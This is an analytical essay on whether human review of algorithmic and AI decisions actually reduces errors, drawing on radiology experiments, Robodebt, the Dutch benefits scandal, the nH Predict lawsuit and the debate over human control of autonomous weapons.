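When an AI's correct outputs outnumber its errors by 19 to 1, a reviewer who catches 40% of the errors but wrongly rejects 3% of the correct outputs does more harm than good. She would break even if she wrongly rejected about 2.1% of them. For her overrides to help, she has to be more than 19 times as likely to override an error as to override a correct output.

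The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the same reviewer can reject up to 10% of its correct outputs before her review does harm. If it's wrong 1% of the time, she can reject only about 0.4%. A hospital that tested its doctors' overrides with an old version of its software therefore can't assume the overrides will still help after an upgrade.

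The mammography and breast-imaging experiments allow a rough check if we count a right answer despite wrong advice as a correction, and a wrong answer despite right advice as a false override. Review helps only if the AI's error rate is higher than f ÷ (d + f), where d is the share of the AI's errors that reviewers correct and f is the share of its right answers that they falsely override.

| Reviewers | Errors corrected (d) | Correct advice spoiled (f) | Review helps if the AI is wrong more than |
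|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 19.8% | about 20% | about 50% of the time |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | 45.5% | about 18% | about 28% of the time |
| Early-stage residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 45.3% | 22.7% | about 33% of the time |
| Advanced residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 89.3% | 9.3% | about 9% of the time |

Even the advanced residents, whose results barely differed between good and bad advice, would make an AI with a 5% error rate less accurate. These figures shouldn't be used as estimates for a real clinic, because experimenters often choose a higher share of difficult cases than doctors usually see. Doctors would change far fewer correct outputs to wrong ones if most of their cases were easy. The table does show why a high catch rate alone is little evidence that review helps.

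### What the calculation assumes

The condition counts every error equally, which is often wrong in medicine, where a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy. In the example with a 3% false-override rate, the reviewer corrects 200 errors and adds 285. If the errors she corrects are on average 1.5 times as harmful as those she adds, correcting 200 prevents as much harm as adding 300 would cause, so her review reduces harm overall. A hospital could account for this by multiplying the left side of the condition by 1.5, but it should choose the multiplier before seeing the result.

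The calculation also compares human review with an AI that acts alone. Compared with a doctor working without AI, a doctor who uses it may do clearly better, even if the AI alone would do better still. The 2024 trial might have shown this if GPT-4 had helped a little more. Accuracy also isn't the only reason to have a person decide, since the people affected may be owed a hearing or someone who can answer for the result.

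Estimating d and f also requires knowing which answers are right. Beck and colleagues had experts check every figure in advance. This is much harder for the intensive-care bed, because nobody finds out whether a patient who didn't get it would have survived with it. The hospital could still estimate d and f by giving its doctors old cases with known outcomes and deliberately including some bad rankings, although the doctors may be more careful if they know it's a test.

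The least safe assumption is that d and f stay the same when the AI's error rate changes. In Dratsch's experiment, 30% of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and in Beck's, four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. People who see that many errors have good reason to keep checking. A doctor whose software is wrong once in 20 cases may check less carefully, which would lower d, but she may also reject fewer correct outputs, which would lower f. The hospital can't tell which effect is larger without measuring d and f at a realistic error rate.

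The example assumes that the reviewer checks all 10,000 outputs. If the hospital could instead pick out 1,000 doubtful cases containing 200 of the AI's 500 errors, she could review only those. With the same catch rate of 40% and false-override rate of 3%, she would correct 80 errors and add 24, leaving 444 in total. She would correct fewer errors than when she reviewed everything, but she would also add far fewer than the 285 she added then, so patients would be better off.

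## What has human review achieved in welfare, justice and insurance?

Agencies and insurers seldom know which of their decisions were wrong, so they usually can't tell how many errors their reviewers catch or introduce. Evidence about real decisions comes instead from inquiries, lawsuits, audits and counts of how often staff changed a tool's recommendation.

### Robodebt: debts without a human check

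In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began to automate its search for welfare overpayments. The scheme, later known as Robodebt, compared the income that recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't explain why, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

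Suppose a student earned nothing for six months while on benefits, then took a job that paid A$1,000 a fortnight for the other six. She earned A$13,000 that year, an average of A$500 a fortnight. Robodebt would have treated her as if she had hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits, although she had reported everything correctly. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written by an expert who reported to the later public inquiry, points out that averaging suits only people with stable earnings. Students were especially likely to get false debts because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

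Before Robodebt, a compliance officer would normally have investigated a mismatch, for example by asking the employer for payslips. The scheme largely removed this step and left people to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Removing the step also made the scheme's scale possible. By Christmas 2016, the government was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Spending half an hour on each would have required about 270 full-time officers.

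People could still appeal to a tribunal, and its members did override the software. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the tribunal rejected income averaging in many first-tier decisions, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Each decision cancelled one person's debt but left the rule in place for everyone else. The department didn't appeal these decisions to the tribunal's higher tier, where a published ruling would have been harder to ignore.

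In November 2019, the Australian government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from APRA, Australia's financial regulator. That month the government also conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt had no lawful basis. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'* reports. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

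In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun notes that Robodebt was not technically AI and sums up the inquiry's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop." A human reviewer would have helped only if allowed to reject averaging. An officer who only checked the software's arithmetic would have found it correct and approved the student's debt. The Commission also wanted agencies to tell people when a decision about them was automated and how to challenge it, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

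### The Dutch benefits scandal: a flag without reasons

In the Netherlands, officials reviewed people whom software had flagged, but they didn't know why it had flagged them. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, used a model that gave applications a risk score and treated a non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Applications with the highest scores went to an official, who could ask for more documents and could reduce or stop the benefit.

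A flag without reasons is hard to overrule. If the official found nothing wrong with an application, she couldn't tell whether the flag was wrong or she had missed something. If her screen had shown that nationality had raised the score, she could have discounted it, and she or her colleagues might have objected to the model itself.

The Dutch tax authority often demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, such as a missing signature. Tens of thousands of parents were affected, and many owed sums they could not repay. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way, and fined it €2.75 million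 in 2021.

Better-informed reviewers would have prevented only part of this harm. The demand for full repayment came from a strict reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court endorsed until October 2019. Many families also came under suspicion because investigators were pursuing their childcare agency, not because the model had given them a high score. An official who knew the reasons for each score could have spared some parents a groundless investigation, but a parent with a missing signature would probably still have received a demand for full repayment.

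### nH Predict: do doctors decide?

In the United States, the argument is about whether humans made the decisions at all. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide public health insurance, mainly to older people. It uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover after leaving hospital.

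In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the company. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that the insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days and that his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The families allege that the tool overrode the judgement of patients' own doctors. The company replied that the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions, according to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*.

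UnitedHealth Group gave the court a more detailed account in February 2026, in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*. Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals. They can approve care, but if they can't tell whether it is necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the case. Only these physicians can refuse cover, and the company says they do so without relying on nH Predict.

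This is close to the division of labour that California law now requires. But even by the company's account, the tool can affect who faces a refusal. Coordinators use it to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, and at each review they either extend the cover or send the case to a physician. A patient with a short predicted stay may therefore have their case sent to a physician earlier. Coordinators have the final say over the dates, so the tool's influence depends on how freely they can depart from its prediction.

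She may have had little freedom. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises a report by the health news site STAT, which said managers set clinical staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For a projected 20-day stay, that is less than five hours. If managers enforced the target for each patient, staff could hardly have used their own judgement. No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true.

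The lawsuit's best-known figure, a 90% error rate, is also weaker evidence than it seems. It is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, we can't tell from this how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong.

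In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law takes precedence over them (*Memorandum Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part*, 2025). Two contract claims survived, and neither depends on any law about AI. UnitedHealth said in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the families can argue that it broke this promise if the software made them instead.

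The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records on the pay and performance evaluation of the staff who recommend care, and on its internal AI review board's oversight of the tool, but not the source code. The judge cited a Senate investigation which found that the rate at which UnitedHealth refused care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company changed contractor and tool together, so the increase alone doesn't establish which change caused it.

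The case is still far from a verdict. On 1 September 2026 the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth add a defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to submit expert evidence. The new defence concerns the plaintiffs' claim for damages. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that customers overpaid because their premiums covered a review by clinicians that they didn't get. Under an earlier timetable, in the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs were to ask by 31 December to represent all affected customers, and the case was to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip, since the court has asked both sides to propose extensions. A parallel suit against another insurer, Humana, is at a similar stage, and its *Scheduling Order* (2026) requires the plaintiffs' expert reports by 15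 October.

### How often do officials override?

Staff in public agencies have overridden some tools very rarely and others most of the time. Poland's employment advisers changed the category an algorithm had given a job seeker in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues at the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group.

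Spanish police have used the VioGén system since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports a violent partner will be attacked again. An officer answers a list of questions, and the resulting risk level helps determine how much protection she gets. In a 2022 external audit, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the automatic level in about 95% of cases. They could raise it but not lower it. This rule prevents officers from wrongly dismissing a warning, but it also leaves some overestimates in place. It makes sense if a missed danger is much worse than unnecessary protection and the police have enough staff to protect everyone at high risk.

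The rule helps only if officers recognise when the score is too low. The New York Times reported in 2024 that in 55 of 98 homicides examined in a judicial review, VioGén had rated the woman as being at low or negligible risk. This isn't the system's error rate, because if most women who report violence receive a low score, many of the deaths could fall in that group even if its members are safer on average. But in each of the 55 cases, an officer could have raised the score and either didn't or didn't raise it enough.

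Judges in Kentucky, by contrast, set aside a default based on risk scores more often than not, according to the economist Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). A 2011 law required them to consider a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant awaiting trial. For people with low or moderate scores, the default was release without money bail, but a judge could depart from it by giving a reason. The law increased releases only slightly, and within a few years judges had drifted back towards their earlier practice.

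The judges' discretion also affected who benefited. Stevenson found that judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges elsewhere, which widened the gap between white and Black defendants across the state. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. It is hard to tell how many of these overrides were mistakes, because a defendant who stays in jail cannot miss a court date. The difference in how judges treated similar defendants is still concerning, however accurate the score is.

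The overseers' positions probably explain much of these differences in override rates. A judge is independent and may face public anger if someone she released commits a crime, whereas a Polish adviser had a manager who might question every change she made.

Field data can't show whether people would have resisted a discriminatory tool, because nobody knows what they would have done with a fair one. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports that the professionals were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with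 the fair system were less biased by gender, though the professionals' own biases still affected them.

In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI. A bank that wanted unbiased lending would therefore have done better to choose the fair system than to tell its staff to watch the unfair one. Staff reviewing a single application may also be unable to see errors built in at the design stage.

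### What a low override rate can't show

A low override rate, as with the Durham police officers who frequently followed their tool, could mean either that the tool is good or that staff approve whatever they see. Suppose two employment offices each review 1,000 outputs and override six, and all 12 overrides are correct.

| | Office with a good tool | Office with a poor tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 8 | 200 |
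| Overrides | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong outputs after review | 2 | 194 |
| Share of errors caught | 75% | 3% |
| Errors expected if someone rechecks 100 accepted outputs | 0.2 | about 20 |

Both offices would report an override rate of 0.6%. The last row shows the simplest way to tell them apart. Experienced staff could decide a random sample of the accepted cases afresh, without seeing the tool's answer. If they saw it, they might copy it too. Their decisions won't be perfect either, and a category like "needs intensive support" may have no agreed right answer, so two people should assess each case to show how much disagreement is normal.

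The office could measure more directly what share of errors staff catch by planting some, as long as it corrected them before anyone lost a benefit. It could also compare job seekers whom advisers moved out of the category the tool assigned with similar people whom they left in it. If those who were moved did no better, the overrides may have been little better than guesses.

Logs can show that a review was too quick to be real. Doctors at the insurer Cigna refused claims in batches at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's summary of the complaint in a separate lawsuit, which Cigna is contesting. If that figure is right, the doctors weren't reading the files, however accurate the software was. A longer review doesn't prove that the reviewer exercised independent judgement, because someone can spend five minutes on a file and still defer to the score.

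An override count can also miss interventions. If a Polish adviser thought the algorithm would put someone in the wrong category, she might have phrased the questions to get answers that led to a different one. The office would then have recorded the output as accepted. Comparing offices and asking staff would help, because an override rate of zero means something different where the manager has banned overrides.

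### Green's case against oversight policies

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that governments shouldn't rely on human oversight to make algorithms safe. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some banned decisions made solely by software, some stressed that staff could depart from its advice, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful".

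Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies require, because they often can't tell good advice from bad. He adds that requiring "meaningful" involvement doesn't solve this, since explanations, training and other usual remedies haven't reliably made people better at telling the difference. The Joint Research Centre's later experiment supports him. The evidence from medicine is more mixed, since some experienced radiologists resisted bad advice well, but an agency would be unwise to assume that its own staff would do as well as those radiologists.

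Green's second objection is that oversight policies legitimise flawed tools. An agency that couldn't defend an unreliable risk score on its merits can adopt it more easily by saying that a judge or caseworker makes the final decision. Teodorescu and colleagues consider it a benefit of oversight that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a human is involved. Green would see a danger in this, because people could trust the system even if the human reviewer catches no errors.

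This objection is harder to test, because it depends on what agencies would have done without the policies. Robodebt affected hundreds of thousands of people without a human reviewer to make it look legitimate, so governments don't always need one to push through a bad system. The nH Predict lawsuit fits Green's concern better. UnitedHealth's main defence is that physicians make the decisions. This is a good defence if they decide independently, but if they mostly confirm the algorithm's projections, their signatures make those projections look like medical judgements.

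Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it should also have to provide evidence that people can oversee this kind of tool effectively. The public and its representatives would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm. Under this proposal, the Polish employment service would have had to show in a trial that busy advisers corrected wrong categories. If they didn't, it would have had to improve the algorithm or abandon it.

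Green's test causes delay, which also harms people if existing human decisions are bad. An agency whose staff wrongly refuse one claim in five may do more harm by spending two years on a study than by adopting an imperfect tool that makes fewer mistakes. The test would be fairer if the agency also had to submit evidence about its current decisions.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human overseers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When a complex automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened, while the reputations of the system and the company that built it survive. Her concern about unfair blame is distinct from the responsibility gap, which is the worry that nobody can fairly be blamed.

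One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and then returned control to them when the plane was hardest to fly.

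The fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018 had a similar aftermath. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault for watching a television show, but crash investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the boredom of watching a car drive itself. Someone who is at fault can still be in a moral crumple zone if their share of the blame is larger than their share of the control.

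People at the top can also be blamed. The Dutch affair brought down a government, and the Robodebt inquiry severely criticised ministers and senior officials. Both scandals involved harm on a scale that no single caseworker could have caused, and both led to long public inquiries with access to internal documents. When a nurse or caseworker approves one bad output, there is less likely to be an inquiry into what her managers knew.

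### What can review achieve if it rarely changes the outcome?

People can accept most of this evidence and still want to keep human review. A person who contests a decision is owed a hearing, and she can benefit from one even if she loses. An appeal can also correct far more than a routine check, because the person affected brings facts that weren't in the file and the reviewer has a specific reason to doubt the decision.

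*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those they appealed. The reversal rate was 97% for appealed refusals by naviHealth, which handled half of all the requests.

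These figures shouldn't be used as evidence against nH Predict, because they concern admission rather than length of stay, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023. The figures may well reflect poor decisions by people, but appeals would be just as useful for correcting poor decisions by software.

Out of 1,000 refusals, patients would appeal 180 and win 171. Review would change only 17% of the refusals, but it would restore care that an insurer had wrongly withheld from 171 patients. Appeals would not correct any mistakes among the other 820 refusals. Those refusals are probably more often correct, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But if a quarter of them were wrong, 205 mistakes would remain, more than the 171 corrected on appeal. Patients who are frail or confused may also be the least able to appeal.

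The other reply is that review has failed because organisations designed it badly. Polish advisers lacked time and support, Dutch officials had no explanation for the flags, and Australian tribunal members could cancel a debt but not the method that produced it. Each fault has an obvious remedy, so the cases are weak evidence of what well-equipped reviewers could do.

This reply is fair, but it could excuse any failure if its supporters never had to show that a better design works. Green's demand for evidence before adoption is a reasonable answer, and defenders of review have little reason to reject it. A health insurer could start by having physicians who haven't seen the first decision re-examine 100 randomly chosen, unappealed refusals each month. If they reversed 25, the insurer would know that it couldn't rely on patients to get its mistakes corrected, and it could reopen similar cases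 without waiting for complaints.

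## Can a human keep the decision to kill?

An army can't undo a killing the way an insurer can reopen a mistaken refusal, so a person who wants to keep the decision to kill has to make it before the weapon strikes. She might make it seconds before, by approving an attack on one target, or hours before, by limiting what a weapon may attack on its own. Most governments accept that people should keep some control over weapons, but they disagree about whether limits set hours earlier are enough and whether the law of war needs a new treaty.

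### From detecting a target to striking it

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy tanks in a valley. The table shows the steps of the attack and what a person could do at each one.

| Step | What happens | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The commander chooses the mission | Limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes |
| Detection | The drone's sensors pick up a large, warm vehicle | Point the sensors elsewhere |
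| Identification | Software or a person classifies the vehicle as a tank | Compare the pictures with other intelligence |
| Selection | Software or a person picks this tank to attack | Approve or reject the attack |
| Attack | The drone dives | Abort, if the radio link still works |
| Assessment | Someone checks what the drone hit | Call off further attacks |

The operator of a remotely piloted drone can identify and select a target herself, while an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that some of these weapons don't use AI. The Israeli-made Harpy, for example, can circle over an area for hours and dive at any radar whose signal matches one in its memory.

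A commander who launches an autonomous weapon approves a kind of target rather than a particular one. This is the central concern of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) warns that users probably won't know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

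Limits set in advance can reduce this uncertainty. Suppose three tractors an hour drive into the valley, and the drone mistakes 2% of them for tanks. On a two-hour mission it would meet six tractors, so it would wrongly attack one about once every eight missions. If it stayed for 24 hours, it would meet 72 and wrongly attack more than one on average. A short time limit prevents most of these errors without anyone vetoing a strike, but the commander can choose a sensible limit only if she knows roughly how much civilian traffic to expect.

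A drone that flies the last stretch alone isn't necessarily autonomous in this sense. If a commander has seen six tanks beside a bridge and orders an attack on those six, people have chosen the targets, but if she orders an attack on any tank in the valley, the drone selects them. The chair of the UN expert group on these weapons made much the same distinction in September 2026, according to a UN transcript of the meeting.

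Software that only proposes targets isn't an autonomous weapon either. It may search phone records and drone footage and give officers a list, but a person decides whether to attack. This is decision support with a person in the loop, though she may have very little time to decide. Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warned in October 2026 that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in war. Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) reports his concern that AI lets forces attack an unprecedented number of targets each day. If a team of officers reviews 48 proposed targets in eight hours, it has ten minutes for each. If the software proposes 480, a person still approves every attack, but the team has only one minute for each target.

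### Who wants a treaty, and who thinks the law is sufficient?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a binding ban on machines that can kill without human control. Fox News' *UN revisits killer robot regulations* reports that he has called them "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant". Such a ban would go further than UNESCO's clause on life and death decisions, which is voluntary and allows exceptions.

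A more detailed proposal from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict and limit, and all autonomous weapons that target people. It would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target in the morning but not by the afternoon, whereas a tank's status rarely changes.

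People change status even more easily. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected at once, and the Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine would reliably respect this. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire weapons that recognise people. However, it doesn't ask for a human to approve every strike. The tank-hunting drone could be lawful under its proposal if the commander set suitable limits. Tanks have crews, so people who object on grounds of dignity to machines deciding whom to kill might find this too permissive.

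Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening treaty negotiations in 2026. At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria argued that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript).

Russia and the United States hold that existing international humanitarian law, the law of war, is sufficient. It already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. At the September meeting, Russia said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that human control was important but each state should decide what form that control takes.

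US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have explained that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but don't have to control it manually. The right level of involvement varies with the weapon and the setting. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before developers start work and again before troops receive them.

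This standard usefully fits very different weapons. A rule that suits a drone over a town would make little sense for a gun that shoots down missiles at sea. But "appropriate" sets no minimum, so a government can apply the directive strictly or loosely without rewriting it, and other countries have no way to enforce it.

Both sides agree that a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians is unlawful. They disagree mainly about whether a commander can apply the law to attacks she doesn't individually choose. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the UN expert group, told Reuters (via ThePrint) that supporters of new rules see a gap because the law places duties on states and people, not on machines. For example, a commander who doesn't know which vehicle a drone will strike can't weigh that vehicle's value against the lives of the people beside it.

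Defenders of existing law can reply that she can weigh the mission as a whole. This is convincing if the valley has no civilians and the mission lasts two hours. It is much less convincing for a week-long mission over a town, where she can't foresee most of what the drone will encounter. Existing law arguably forbids the week-long mission already, so a treaty would help most by setting limits that outsiders could check, such as a ban on certain targets.

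### Friendly aircraft and the Patriot

The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 are evidence against the view that human approval prevents errors. The Patriot is a US ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. Early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. According to the British military inquiry, the system had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at radars. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they approved the launch.

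On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre writes that the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired without a separate order. People were therefore in the loop when the Tornado was lost and on the loop for the F/A-18, and in both cases they acted on the machine's mistake.

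A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot operators had been trained to trust the software, and that this training suited a war with heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots faced only nine ballistic missile attacks. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been false. A crew would expect far fewer from such a low error rate.

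None of the main positions would clearly have prevented these deaths. The Red Cross's proposal would allow a Patriot to attack missiles and warplanes because they are military by nature. The US directive, written later, exempts from its senior review some supervised weapons that defend against sudden attacks. A treaty requiring realistic tests might have helped more than one requiring a human to approve each launch, if the tests had included many friendly aircraft.

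### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. They also said that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

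If those figures applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been listed by mistake, and one officer could have approved every name in about 26 eight-hour days. Checking that the target is a man would remove almost none of the errors, since most men aren't militants. But the report doesn't establish that the army attacked everyone on the list, and neither calculation estimates how many people the army killed by mistake.

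The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an army can require an independent examination and still have officers who skip it. The army could settle much of the dispute by showing investigators which evidence the officer opened for each strike, how long she looked at it, and how often officers removed names from the list. Its account would be much more credible if officers had removed about 10% of the names, and mostly names that didn't belong on the list.

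Lavender selects names but doesn't attack anyone, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover it. The law of war does, because it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whether an informer or a computer suggested it. This supports the view that existing law applies to new technology, but gives less support to the claim that existing law is sufficient. If the officers' account is accurate, the legal duty to verify did little to slow approvals.

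### When there is no time or no signal

The best military argument against a human veto is that people are sometimes too slow. A missile that flies at 900 metres a second and first appears on a ship's radar 27 kilometres away will arrive in 30 seconds. If ten arrived together, an officer who had to approve each shot would have three seconds per missile. For this reason, some warships have guns that can detect and shoot at missiles automatically once the crew has switched them on.

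Few supporters of a treaty want to ban such guns. The guns fire at objects rather than people, they protect a small area for a short time, and the crew can turn them off. The argument from speed is therefore strongest for a use the Red Cross would allow anyway. A commander who sends a drone to hunt for tanks usually chooses when to attack, and can often wait for a person to check the image.

An officer could object that the tanks may be visible for only a minute, and that an enemy whose drones don't wait will destroy hers first. That disadvantage is real, and is a reason for limits that bind both sides. But Geiss warns that opaque and fast-moving AI systems increase the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation. If two armies let their weapons respond to each other within seconds, a false alarm could start a battle before either commander could phone the other.

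Lost communications are a harder problem. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator as the drone nears its target. If the drone needs permission to strike, or always turns back when it loses the signal, jamming can stop every attack.

One answer is for the operator to choose the target while the link to the drone still works, then let the drone fly the last stretch by itself. Suppose the target is a tank 600 metres away and the drone flies at 20 metres a second. It will be out of human control for 30 seconds, about as long as many artillery shells are in the air, and gunners can't recall those either. A child could still run towards the tank in that time, but the operator knew which tank she was attacking and what was around it. That is very different from a drone that loses contact and then searches a valley for two hours.

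If a drone loses contact before anyone has chosen a target, the commander can control it only through the limits she set before launch. Those limits may be enough for an attack on an isolated column of tanks. Near a town, the drone should return or land, even though the army will miss some chances to attack and lose some drones. A commander who can't accept this can use another weapon.

The war in Ukraine has given both armies a strong reason to build drones that can cope with jamming. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) mentions growing alarm over autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. It cites activists who allege that some armed drones already choose their own targets, but who say that such drones have appeared in a few instances and are not yet widespread. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* describes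 Ukrainian operators who increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one. Manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without operators, but say that people will keep the decision to strike.

These allegations are difficult to verify. A video of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether an operator picked the truck, software picked it after the link failed, or software was in charge from the start. Investigators would need the drone's log, with the time of the operator's last command and the target selected at that moment. Without such records, a rule against autonomous strikes would be hard to enforce, and an army could struggle to prove that it had obeyed the rule.

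### What did states agree in 2026?

States discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. An expert group spent three years drafting possible elements of a new agreement. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text* (CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, 2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

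By the start of September 2026, paragraph 36 of the draft set out what this would involve. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon, and its attacks would be limited in target type, area, time, scale and number. Only a human could change the weapon's targets and mission, and people would have to be able to deactivate it.

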